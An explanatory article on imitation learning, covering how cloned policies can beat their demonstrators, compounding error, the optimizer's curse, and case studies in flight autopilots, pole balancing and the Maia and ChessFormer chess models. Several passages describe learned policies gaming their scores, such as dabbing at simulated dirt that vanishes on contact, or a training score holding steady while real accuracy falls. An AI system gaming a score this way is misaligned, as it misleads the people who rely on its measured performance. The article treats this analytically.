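# When learned policies outperform their training data, and when the gain is only an artefact of the simulator

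## How a learner can do better than its examples

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a skill from recordings of someone or something that already has it. Engineers use it for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs. The early training of a language model is also a form of imitation, since the model learns to predict human text piece by piece. The trained program usually performs somewhat worse than its source, but sometimes it performs better. Researchers have reported such improvements since around 1990, some of which carried over to the real task and some of which existed only in the simulator where the program had trained.

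### Policies, demonstrations and scores

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot arm washing a cup as a running example. Cameras and joint sensors track the situation from moment to moment, and a rule called the policy turns each situation into a movement. Writing this rule by hand for every cup in every position is impractical, so a person steers the arm through the task a few hundred times while a computer stores the camera images and the movements the person commanded. Each recording is a demonstration and the person is the demonstrator, though an older control program can also fill that role.

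Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. Training scores the policy only on how closely it matches the recordings, not on whether it succeeds at the task, such as getting a cup clean.

Reinforcement learning starts from a score instead, such as a point for a clean cup, with a small deduction for every second and a large one for breakage. The total over one attempt is the return. The policy makes many attempts, and the training procedure raises the probability of the actions that led to high returns. Attempts on a real machine can be costly or unsafe, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, so a good deal of the practice takes place in a simulator. A simulator is any program that stands in for the real task, whether a physics engine, a game emulator, a learned model of the world or a language model playing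 a customer. If a policy cleans 95 per cent of simulated cups and 60 per cent of real ones, the difference of 35 percentage points is its reality gap.

### The claimed ceiling

Many researchers hold that a learner can do no better than its demonstrations. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) states without qualification that a model trained to imitate can "at best, become as good as the demonstrator". *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) says more cautiously that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert, and lists methods that add a further mechanism to make this possible.

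A learner that copies its demonstrator perfectly will do no better than the demonstrator on average. Suppose the demonstrator drops one cup in twenty. A perfect copy chooses every movement, including the mistakes, with the same probabilities as the demonstrator, so it reaches the same situations equally often, drops one cup in twenty, and earns the same average return. More recordings can make a copy more accurate, but they don't make it better than the demonstrator.

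But the argument assumes that the learner copies perfectly, has a single demonstrator, and learns only from the recordings. If any of these assumptions is relaxed, the learner can do better than its examples.

A policy that copies its demonstrator imperfectly does better than an exact copy when what it leaves out is mostly error. Suppose washing a cup takes ten steps, and the demonstrator gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, slipping in a different way each time. The demonstrator completes all ten steps correctly in 0.9¹⁰ of attempts, or about 35 per cent. A policy that always makes the demonstrator's most common movement at each step completes all ten every time. But the policy will still copy any mistake the demonstrator makes consistently, such as never rinsing the inside of the cup.

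With many demonstrators, the same mechanism amounts to a majority vote. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by training a small language model on text from 100 artificial experts. Each expert knew only 20 per cent of a set of invented facts and was wrong about the rest independently of the others. The trained model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it drew answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts. The model had therefore learned the errors along with the facts, and the gain came from how the researchers selected its answers (a low sampling temperature).

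A policy can also outperform its demonstrators by combining their strengths. If one person grips the cup well but rinses it badly, and another does the reverse, a policy that grips like the first and rinses like the second outperforms both. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, a cloned policy can outperform both only if the expert who is better on a given input is also, on the whole, more likely to have supplied the data for it. If most of the rinsing examples come from the person who rinses badly, the cloned policy will rinse badly too.

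The remaining way to do better is to add a score and optimise it, using the demonstrations as a starting point. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an established technique called the Q-filter. In each recorded situation, the learner estimates the return from the demonstrator's action and from its own, and imitates the demonstrator only where the demonstrator's action has the higher estimate. The paper's own method replaces this yes-or-no choice with a weight that reflects how sure the learner is of the comparison. With both methods, poor demonstrations lose influence as the policy improves.

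The score and the learner's existing abilities then limit how much it can improve. In one of Verma's own training runs, the score held steady at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Verma also found that reinforcement learning raised a language model's first-attempt accuracy by about two points, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. That model had become more reliable at problems it could already solve, but showed no sign of being able to solve a wider range.

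### Why clones usually fall short

Most cloned policies perform worse than their demonstrators, and the standard explanation is compounding error. For example, a cloned policy might nudge a cup into a corner of the sink. No demonstrator let that happen, so no recording covers it, and the policy's next movement is more likely to be wrong than its last.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case, from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let ε be the probability that the clone errs at a given step, measured in the situations that the demonstrator reached, and let T be the number of steps. If errors stayed isolated, the clone would make about εT of them. But a slip at step t can spoil all of the remaining T − t steps, and adding this up over the whole task gives a total that grows with T².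 With J for the expected total cost of a policy, and a cost of at most 1 per step, the bound is

J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

If errors stayed isolated, a clone with an error rate of one in a thousand would average 0.1 errors per attempt at a 100-step task, while the bound allows as many as 10. Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, in which the clone acts, the expert labels the situations the clone reached with the correct actions, and the clone retrains on the enlarged dataset. The number of extra errors then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided that the expert could recover quickly from the clone's mistakes.

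Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the T² penalty comes partly from how the clone is trained. They analyse training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gives to the demonstrator's action. Under that loss, the gap to the demonstrator need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total return stays within a fixed range and the learner's set of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's without being too large. Their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game were consistent with this.

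Imitation is harder for robots because their actions are continuous quantities, such as forces and angles, which a clone never matches exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic clone can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. In a deliberately difficult example, applying no control did worse than the learned policies at first but eventually beat them all. The paper also identifies ways to avoid this growth, including demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations and policies that commit to several actions at a time.

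It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines whether compounding error explains why robots often succeed more when they carry out several actions before looking again. Compounding error played a significant part only in the smallest data set, which had 100 demonstrations.

This theory concerns how much worse a clone may perform than its demonstrator. The clone need not perform worse, and where the demonstrator chose a poor action, departing from it can help.

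### Better than whom

"Better than the demonstrations" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. Suppose three people each record three washes, and a judge scores each wash out of 100.

| Demonstrator | Scores of the three recordings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60, 70, 80 | 70 |
| Ben | 40, 50, 90 | 60 |
| Carla | 50, 50, 50 | 50 |

Suppose the average demonstrator scores 60, the best demonstrator, Ann, averages 70, and the best single recording, one of Ben's, scores 90. A policy that averages 65 beats the average demonstrator but is still worse than Ann. A policy that averages 75 beats Ann too, though not Ben's best recording. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines its title word by this second standard, which requires the model's expected score on the test to exceed that of every expert who supplied its data.

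Beating the best recording is even harder, and the comparison is slightly unfair. Ben averages 60, so his 90 was probably partly luck, which has much less effect on a policy's average over many attempts. Comparing a policy's best attempt with the demonstrators' average is unfair in the other direction.

### Why a high simulated score can mislead

Luck of this sort can also inflate a score when a developer tests several policies and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and each measured score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each measurement is unbiased, but the highest of the ten overstates its policy's quality by an average of 1.54 standard deviations of the noise. James Smith and Robert Winkler published this calculation in 2006 under the name "the optimizer's curse", and Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's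 Curse* (2019) reproduces it. The average overstatement is 0.56 standard deviations with two policies and 0.85 with three, and it keeps rising, but more slowly, as more are added.

Suppose each of the ten kitchen policies really cleans 70 per cent of cups, and the developer tests each one on 100 simulated washes. The standard deviation of a measured success rate is then about 4.6 points, so the winner will typically score about 77 per cent, even though it is no better than the others. Running four times as many washes per policy would halve this seven-point overestimate.

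The effect does not depend on the policies being equally good. Call the policy with the highest measured score W and the truly best one B. W's measured score is at least as high as B's, and its true value is at most B's, so W's score is overstated by at least as much as B's. B's overstatement averages zero because the noise did not affect the choice of B, so W's score is never too low on average. Real differences between the policies reduce the problem. In Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), the revised overstatement for three alternatives is 0.85 standard deviations when they are equal, 0.54 when neighbours are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. A closely related quantity in robotics is called simulation optimization bias.

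This kind of chance inflation is easy to correct by testing the winning policy on a new set of simulated washes, where its expected score is again 70 per cent.

Repeated testing does not remove the effect of a lasting flaw in the simulator. Gao and colleagues' survey describes a household simulator, OmniGibson, in which particles of dirt disappear as soon as a tool touches them. A policy trained there could learn to dab at each spot without scrubbing and still get a perfect score, even across a thousand new simulated washes. This is simulator exploitation, and further tests in the same simulator would only make the false score look more reliable. The survey also reports a cabinet-handling experiment in which training in an exact digital copy of the scene gave 100 per cent success in simulation and 25 per cent in reality. That policy may have fitted one scene too closely without exploiting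 any particular error, but more simulated trials would not have exposed the gap either.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large a false gain can be when a fitted model is used to evaluate decisions. They study the assignment of refugees to cities, where analysts fit a model to past employment records, choose the assignments it favours, and then use a model to estimate the benefit. They built an artificial data set, closely matched to a real programme, in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual methods still reported employment gains of around 60 per cent. Evaluating the assignments with a second model, fitted to separate data, works when the errors are pure noise, but they prove that it can fail when the models are biased, because both may err in the same direction. This can happen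 because the models' form is too simple, or because the fitting procedure pulls estimates towards zero where data are thin.

The gains published for real refugee programmes may still be correct despite this result, and one of the teams behind them has since produced estimates without such a model. When past assignments were random, Bastani and colleagues treat an alternative to modelling as the gold standard. It uses only the cases in which the real decision matched the one the new policy would have made, so every outcome it counts was actually observed.

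## Flight and pole-balancing controllers cloned from human operators

Skilled operators such as fighter pilots and crane drivers often cannot explain what they do, because they react too quickly for conscious reasoning. The instructions they write down afterwards tend to fail when used as programs. Around 1990, several researchers instead recorded operators using a simulator and had a learning program derive rules from the recordings. These rules could then control the same simulator, sometimes better than the operator had. Donald Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie found this improvement in a pole-balancing experiment published in 1990 and named it the clean-up effect.

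### Averaging out the operator's errors

In pole balancing, an operator pushes a cart left or right along a short track to keep a pole hinged to the cart from falling. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie quotes a 1969 passage he wrote with R. A. Chambers, which explained the clean-up effect before it had that name. The passage describes a program called BOXES, which divided the possible states of the cart and pole into regions, or boxes, and counted how often the operator pushed each way in each box. When BOXES took control, it always made the more frequent push. People vary what they do in the same situation, and a single wrong push can bring the pole down. Always choosing the more frequent push removes this variation, so Chambers and Michie argued that even a mediocre operator's records could yield a much better strategy.

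How well this works depends on the number of recordings in each box. Suppose the operator pushes in the correct direction on 80 per cent of visits to a box, and the mistakes are independent. A program trained on one visit will copy the wrong push 20 per cent of the time. With five visits, the majority of pushes will be correct about 94 per cent of the time, and with 25 visits, more than 99.9 per cent. Lowering a language model's sampling temperature has a similar effect.

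But more accurate control does not always earn a higher score. Michie describes a version of the task, programmed by John White, in which the score depended mainly on how often the cart crossed the middle of the track. The clone kept close to the middle, as the human expert did, but balanced the pole more accurately. It scored poorly because it made fewer of the errors and corrections that had carried the expert's cart back and forth across the middle. The clone had no information about the score, so it could not distinguish a harmless wobble from one that earned points.

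### Learning to Fly

Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie applied the method to a much harder task in *Learning to Fly* (1992). Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times, using a mouse as the control stick and keys for the thrust and flaps. The flight plan had seven stages: take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn left towards the runway, line up, descend, and land. Whenever a pilot changed a control, the simulator logged the change along with the aircraft's speed, position and attitude. Each flight produced up to 1,000 of these records, and the full data set held about 90,000.

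A program called C4.5 turned the logs into decision trees. A decision tree is a series of tests on the situation, such as whether the nose is more than four degrees above the horizon, and each path through the tests ends in an action. The researchers built a separate tree for each of four controls (elevators, rollers, thrust and flaps) in each of the seven stages, which makes 28 trees per pilot. They hand-wrote the code that switched between stages.

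Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, explains how the team accounted for human reaction time. A pilot takes at least a second to respond to something unexpected, so by the time the pilot acts, the aircraft is no longer in the state that prompted the action. The team therefore paired each action with a slightly earlier state, then delayed the autopilot's own actions by the same amount. One take-off rule pulls the stick back until the nose reaches 4 degrees, but because of the delay the nose rises to about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot usually reached.

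The team also kept the three pilots' data separate because the pilots flew the same plan in different ways. One pilot may hold altitude by adjusting the throttle and another by adjusting the elevators, and a tree trained on both could mix parts of the two methods. Urbancic and Bratko, whose 1994 review Michie summarises, found that the best clones in all four tasks they examined came from one person's recordings. In these experiments, then, the improvement came from removing one operator's inconsistencies rather than combining the strengths of several operators.

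### What pruning removes

An unpruned decision tree will add a branch for almost every slip in the log. Pruning removes branches that rest on few examples, or whose removal does not make the tree less accurate. Each remaining branch reflects what the pilot did on many occasions, so pruning has the same effect on a tree as counting had in BOXES.

*Learning to Fly* gives an example in which the early tree had cause and effect reversed. Opening the throttle makes an aircraft go faster, so flight logs pair high thrust with the conditions it produces, and a program trained only on these pairs can produce a rule that treats a result of high thrust as a reason for it. One thrust rule contained this kind of error when the minimum split size, the number of events C4.5 needs to divide a branch, was 5. The error disappeared when the researchers raised the minimum to 500. That is a severe restriction,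 given that Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, count 1,804 training examples for the take-off stage and 8,428 for the landing.

The researchers pruned the tree progressively harder, testing it in the simulator each time, until the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft. They then kept the smallest tree that still worked. The trees learned only by imitation, but the method also selected for success, because a person chose among the clones according to how they flew. Even after pruning, the landing rules ran to 8,542 lines when written as a computer program, compared with 221 for take-off.

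Pruning a cloned decision tree can remove a subtle skill along with the operator's errors. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko describes a pole-balancing tree that lost every reference to the cart's position and speed, although the task was to bring the cart to the middle of the track. Their influence on the student's pushes was too irregular to survive pruning. By experimenting with the simulator, Bratko found that an operator could steer the cart indirectly by reversing the force at slightly different pole angles on the left and right. This made the pole's swings lopsided and gradually pushed the cart in one direction. The pruned tree could still balance the pole but had lost this way of steering, so Bratko had to restore it with rules worked out by hand.

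### How good is the evidence for smoother flight?

The 1992 team noticed that the autopilot held a steadier glide path than the pilot whose flights it had learned from, but this was an informal observation without a measured comparison. Sammut's explanation is that a pilot's log contains many needless actions, caused by inconsistency or lapses of attention, and that C4.5 appears to have pruned them.

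That explanation is plausible, but the autopilot had other sources of smoothness. The researchers had filtered the logs to remove the stick's intermediate positions as it moved. They also set each control to the average of several recent outputs from the rules, and Sammut notes that averaging more outputs made the changes gentler. Even an unpruned tree would have flown more smoothly with this averaging, so some of the steadiness may have come from the researchers' engineering. Sammut does not separate the two effects.

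Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023), in *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, measured the effect with explicit scores. They recorded 25 amateurs, some complete beginners, flying three aerobatic manoeuvres in Microsoft Flight Simulator X. A formula added up the errors in each attempt, such as drifting off the heading or flying an uneven loop. The researchers ranked about 150 to 160 recordings of each manoeuvre by score and trained neural networks on all of them, or on the best 90, 75 or 60 per cent.

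The clearest gain came in the Split-S, in which the aircraft rolls upside down and pulls through a half-loop towards the ground. The network trained on the best 90 per cent of the recordings made five test flights, and four of them scored among the best quarter of the human recordings. So the network did better than a typical amateur attempt, but this does not show that it beat the best of the 25 pilots. Part of the gain may come from discarding the worst recordings, which uses the score during training. For the Immelmann, a half-loop upwards followed by a half-roll, results improved as the researchers removed bad examples, then worsened when they kept only the best 60 per cent. That left fewer than 100 recordings, which may have been too few or too alike.

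On the third manoeuvre, the Half Cuban Eight, the network trained on the best 60 per cent had the lowest errors but was less flexible. It would begin the manoeuvre only at close to 200 knots, though 140 knots is enough for the loop and the aircraft's top speed is only 240. The researchers preferred the 75 per cent version for this reason. They also point out that five flights per version are too few for advanced statistics, and picking the best of four versions on so few flights tends to overstate its performance. Every test took place in the simulator that had supplied the recordings.

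### Why good pilots make bad teachers

*Learning to Fly* remarks that good pilots make bad teachers. A good pilot seldom gets into trouble, so the log contains few examples of recovery. Sammut's example is straight and level flight in still air. Once the aircraft is at the right height and heading, the pilot has nothing to do, so the learning program gets almost no data on how to return to that state after a disturbance.

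In 1994, Arentz tested a remedy by adding random disturbances, such as turbulence, to the pilots' flights. The pilots then had to keep correcting the aircraft, and the rules learned from these flights still worked when conditions varied. The finding fits the theory of compounding error, but it complicates the idea that a clone improves by leaving out pilots' mistakes. The clone should still learn how pilots recover from those mistakes, and if recoveries are rare, heavy pruning may remove them too.

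The main weakness of these early clones was their lack of robustness. Michie and Camacho built a similar autopilot for a simulated F-16 fighter and described it in a 1994 report. In a later correction in *AI Magazine*, they admitted that the report had understated this problem in the flying model.

In 1997, Bratko assessed cloning in pole balancing, flying, crane driving and electrical discharge machining, a way of cutting metal with sparks. Standard learning programs had produced successful clones in all four tasks, and in each task clones had occasionally outperformed the people they were trained on. But a given set of recordings did not guarantee a successful clone, and successful clones usually coped poorly with changes in the task. For example, Urbancic and Bratko trained clones that moved loads with a simulated crane better than the volunteers they had learned from, but Sammut reports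 that these clones could not handle much variation in the starting conditions or disturbances along the way.

Kerr and Kibira got a more encouraging result with a simulated production line from a telephone factory. They recorded a skilled scheduler assigning workers over 200 shifts, then tested the clone on 25 further shifts with random variations. According to Sammut, they found that the clone did at least as well as the scheduler. However, the scheduler reassigns workers only occasionally, so a poor decision does not destabilize the line within seconds, as it might an aircraft.

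Bain and Sammut trace the brittleness to the form of the rules, which link situations directly to actions and contain no goals. A pilot who is too low knows that the aircraft must climb and can either add thrust or raise the nose, whereas a clone can only repeat what the pilot did in similar recorded situations, and may fail completely where there are none. Their alternative learns the pilot's goals and the effects of each control separately. It needed 680 lines of code for the landing stage instead of 8,542, but had so far managed only a reasonable approach to the runway, not a landing. In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, Suc and Bratko similarly learned the operator's trajectories separately from the behaviour of the machine, and found that this usually worked better than cloning actions directly.

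### Faults in the simulator

The flight simulator used for *Learning to Fly* had inconsistent timing and an unrealistic rudder. The researchers thought the varying timing forced the autopilot to be somewhat robust, because a rule that relied on exact timing would not have worked reliably. The rudder did no harm because none of the pilots used it. Bain and Sammut later disabled it.

A reinforcement learner given the same simulator might have tried the rudder and found a manoeuvre that scored well but was impossible in a real aircraft. The clones could not do this, because their trees covered only the controls that the pilots had used. Imitation generally gives a policy less chance to exploit a simulator than a search for high scores does, but a clone might still exploit one by combining familiar actions in a way that its demonstrator never did.

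In Bratko's pole-balancing study, eight students tried to control a simulated cart and pole without knowing what they were controlling. They saw only four bars, whose heights showed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Bratko's team ran the simulation at one-eighth of real speed to make the task easier. Two students who had succeeded at least once then spent about a week trying to write their skill down as a program, but none of their programs completed the task.

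One of the two, Andrej Zalar, later cloned his own skill with a learning program called RETIS. By then he knew what the system was and could see an animation of it. He recorded two especially careful attempts and used the first ten seconds of each. After drastic pruning, the resulting tree had only a few branches and controlled the cart well, but not in the way Zalar had. At each time step, the controller could only push left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Zalar usually kept pushing the same way for five to eight steps, while the clone reversed at almost every step, about five times as often as he did.

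The two recordings supplied 999 time points from 20 seconds of simulated time, or about 50 per second. Zalar therefore reversed the force roughly six to ten times per simulated second, and the clone up to about 50 times. Frequent reversals carried no penalty in the simulator because the full force switched direction instantly.

A real motor needs time to change its force. Suppose the force approaches the commanded value exponentially, with a time constant τ, and the command reverses every T seconds. The force then peaks in each direction at tanh(T/(2τ)) times the commanded value. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a motor would reach about 99 per cent of the commanded force at Zalar's fastest usual rhythm of one reversal every 100 milliseconds, but only about 46 per cent at the clone's rhythm of one every 20 milliseconds.

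The clone might still balance a real pole, because under such rapid switching the pole responds mainly to the average force. But each correction would arrive late, and the constant reversals would wear the motor and gears more. A fast enough drive could reduce both problems. Bratko reports no trial on a physical cart, so it is unknown whether the clone would have worked on one.

Bratko's main concern was that the clone gave little insight into how Zalar balanced the pole. Its movements looked more like a textbook controller's than like his. Bratko therefore converted the recordings into rough descriptions of what a person could perceive, such as whether the pole was leaning left or right and which way it was turning, and added the direction of the previous push. The tree without the cart's position came from this data. Combined with the hand-made steering rules, it produced a controller whose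 movements closely resembled Zalar's. This controller was far from optimal, but in the simulator it tolerated changes to the starting state and to the parameters of the cart and pole.

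## Chess models that outrank the players they learned from

The flight and pole-balancing clones each learned from one person, so they could remove only that person's inconsistencies. In chess, a model can imitate many thousands of people. Online chess sites store billions of games and give every player a rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. Under the standard formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent of the points, counting a draw as half a point. A model that plays rated games gets a rating too, so researchers can compare it with the players it learned from.

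### Maia

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) presents Maia, a set of nine chess models trained to predict human moves. The aim was to build a human-like opponent rather than a strong one. Each model covers a band of 100 rating points, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999, and learned from 12 million games on Lichess, a free chess site. Unlike most chess programs, Maia doesn't search through possible continuations before moving. Each model takes in the current position and the last six moves by each side, then plays the legal move it rates most probable for a human in its rating band.

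Even so, the weakest Maia outranks the players it learned from. Lichess keeps a separate rating for each format, and on 29 May 2024 the model's Lichess bot, maia1, was rated 1582 in classical chess, 1513 in rapid and 1432 in blitz. The classical rating was nearly 400 points above the top of its training band. The ratings moved by a few dozen points around that time. One copy of the bot's Lichess page shows 1606 for classical and 1469 for blitz, and another shows 1454 for rapid.

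| Format | Minutes per player | maia1's rating | Lead over a player rated 1199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz | 3 to 8 | 1432–1469 | 233–270 |
| Rapid | 8 to 15 | 1454–1513 | 255–314 |
| Classical | more than 15 | 1582–1606 | 383–407 |

Maia's training games came from all three formats, but classical games are probably a small share of them. In a large sample of games by strong Lichess players, 75 per cent were blitz, 24 per cent rapid and only 1 per cent classical (Badanin 2026, *CHSM8*). Blitz and rapid are therefore the fairer comparison. A lead of 233 to 314 points still means scoring about 79 to 86 per cent against the best players in the training band. However, the rating scale may have drifted since the training games were played, in 2019 or earlier, and the people who choose to challenge the bot may not be typical of the site.

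Part of the lead probably comes from time pressure. A human's rating reflects blunders made with seconds left, but Maia never learned from those blunders because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg removed all moves made after either player had less than 30 seconds remaining. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) measures a related effect by comparing two imitating models, only one of which has access to the clock. In positions where the human was critically short of time, the model without the clock played better than the human standard by 14.9 centipawns per move (a centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn). The model with the clock was within 1.4 centipawns of that standard.

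In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that every Maia model plays above the rating band it was trained on. They explain that playing Maia 1100 is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

A model trained on many players can also avoid one player's consistent mistakes, which the clean-up effect leaves in place. If one chess player always brings the queen out too early and most others do not, a model of the whole group will usually keep the queen at home. Players do seem to have consistent habits. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) reports that a Maia further trained on one person's games could predict up to 65 per cent of that person's moves, compared with about 53 per cent for the best general model.

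### Why an exact imitator cannot beat its best demonstrator

The committee explanation depends on Maia always playing its most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that reproduces the whole range of its demonstrators' choices does not get this benefit.

Suppose there are k demonstrators. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that demonstrator i plays move y in position x, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that move, such as the resulting chance of winning. Let R(f) be the average reward that a policy f earns over a fixed set of test positions. If m is the trained model, transcendence means that

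R(m) > max R(fᵢ),

where the maximum is over all k demonstrators.

Now suppose that each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the recorded move in every position. The recordings then contain each move with the average of the demonstrators' probabilities:

[f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] / k.

With unlimited data and no restriction on what the model can represent, training with the logarithmic loss makes m equal to this average, since any other set of probabilities has a higher expected loss. The expected reward in a position is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

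R(m) = [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] / k ≤ max R(fᵢ).

A model that exactly imitates a group of players earns the average of their rewards, so it cannot outperform the best of them. If three players earn average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the model earns 0.5.

The proof assumes that demonstrators contribute equally and that the test positions are fixed in advance. In a real game, a model's early moves affect which positions it faces later. A model that plays the opening like one person and the endgame like another might beat both.

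### Low temperature as a vote

A model can choose its moves with different probabilities from those it learned. Lowering the sampling temperature, T, shifts probability towards the moves that were already most likely. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the best move in a position has a probability of 40 per cent and six other moves have 10 per cent each. At T = 1 these probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the program squares them, giving 0.16 for the best move and 0.01 for each of the others. It then rescales them to sum to 1, which gives the best move 0.16/0.22, or about 73 per cent. The best move's probability rises to about 98 per cent at T = 0.25 and approaches 100 per cent as T approaches zero.

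This amounts to a vote among the demonstrators. The best move wins if it has more support than any other single move, even without a majority. In the example, the demonstrators play the best move 40 per cent of the time and split the other 60 per cent among six worse moves. Suppose the strongest demonstrator finds the best move in half of such positions. The exact imitator, at 40 per cent, does worse than that player, but the same model at T = 0.5 does better, with no further training.

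Zhang and colleagues' temperature formula replaces each probability q with e^(q/T) before rescaling, whereas language-model software usually applies the exponential to the model's raw scores, which is equivalent to raising the probabilities to a power. The two versions can differ a lot at moderate temperatures. At T = 1, the paper's formula would cut the probability of the best move in the example from 40 to about 18 per cent. But as T approaches zero, both versions give all the probability to the most likely move (or share it equally if there is a tie), and the proofs depend only on this limit.

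The main theorem follows from this. As the temperature falls, the model's average reward approaches what it would earn by always playing its most probable move. If that is more than the best demonstrator earns, the model beats the best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature. Otherwise, lowering the temperature towards zero will not produce transcendence. The theorem does not determine which case applies to a particular group of players.

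### When the players share a mistake

Voting fails when many players make the same mistake. Suppose 45 per cent of players choose a tempting blunder, 35 per cent choose the best move, and 10 per cent choose each of two other moves. An exact imitator would play the best move about a third of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the blunder's share to 59 per cent, and near zero the model almost always plays it. Training on more games from the same players would only increase the model's confidence in the blunder.

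Abreu and colleagues say this kind of improvement requires uncorrelated errors. In practice the errors can be somewhat correlated, as long as the best move is still the most common one in enough positions. In a game with only the two kinds of position described above, voting would find the best move more often than exact imitation if the first kind made up more than about 37 per cent of positions. But finding the best move more often doesn't always mean playing better, because a single shared blunder that loses the queen may outweigh many small improvements.

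Real players share mistakes. Maia Chess gives an example in which White can advance a pawn to b6, attacking Black's queen. The move is tempting but wrong, because the queen captures on c5 and White loses most of a large advantage. The models trained on players rated 1100 to 1400 all choose it, while those trained on players rated 1500 and above choose the correct capture on a6. Maia 1100 already plays its most probable move, so lowering the temperature could not correct this mistake.

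The same source reports that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact move about 25 per cent of the time, which no model could do if blunders were purely random. Maia would not have played the other blunders in those positions, so a vote can still remove many of them. But Maia does not necessarily make only a quarter as many blunders as people do, because when a blunder is the most common choice, Maia plays it every time, even though some players at that level would have avoided it.

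### ChessFormer

Maia's rating cannot show how much of its lead comes from voting, because its designers had also filtered out the moves made in time trouble. A cleaner test changes the temperature and leaves the model alone. Zhang and colleagues did this with ChessFormer, a set of language models with 50 million parameters each. (*Chessformer*, a 2026 design for chess models, is a different system with almost the same name.)

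ChessFormer learned from Lichess games from January to October 2023, using the same training method as a language model. Each game is a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the model learns to predict the next character. It isn't given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Three versions were trained, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit: 1000, 1300 or 1500.

At a temperature of 0.001, the versions capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The version capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

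The model with the lowest cap learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, yet it played at close to the average level on Lichess. In 2020, when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg described the site, about 5 per cent of its players were rated below 1000 and the average was 1525. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues put the model at about 1450, but even that 450-point lead over the best players in its data would mean scoring about 93 per cent against them.

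To find out where the improvement came from, they took 100 games that the version capped at 1000 played at near-zero temperature against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, set to a weak level. At each of the model's turns, they sampled 100 alternative moves from the same model at a temperature of 1. Full-strength Stockfish then estimated the chance of winning after each move and ranked the available moves.

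| | T = 1 | T = 0.75 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model plays the engine's first choice | 22.6% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| Model plays one of the engine's top five | 56.3% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Average estimated chance of winning | 37.8% | 38.8% | 40.0% |

The average gain in the chance of winning was only 2.15 percentage points per move. The temperature made little difference in most positions, but in some the gain was more than five points. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and that the vote mainly removes those mistakes.

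Maia shows a similar pattern. Maia 1100 is best at predicting the moves of players rated 1200 to 1299, only one band above its training data, but its own rating is well over 1400. Avoiding a few blunders can decide many games while barely changing how well its moves match those of people near its training level. Matching accuracy is only weak evidence here, since stronger players' moves are generally easier to predict.

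ChessFormer was still a modest player. Even at the lowest temperature, it chose a different move from the engine's first choice in about 70 per cent of positions, and its average chance of beating the weakened Stockfish was below 50 per cent.

### Why the version capped at 1500 did not improve

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players in the model's training data were too alike. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, so a vote among many players rated 1000 produces play close to the 1500 level. The same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000, perhaps because the stronger player knows things that the weaker ones have never learned.

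As a test, the researchers sampled a million games from each of the three data sets and picked out positions that occurred more than 100 times. They measured how widely the players' choices varied in those positions using entropy, which is high when people choose many different moves and low when most choose the same one. Entropy was highest in the data set capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

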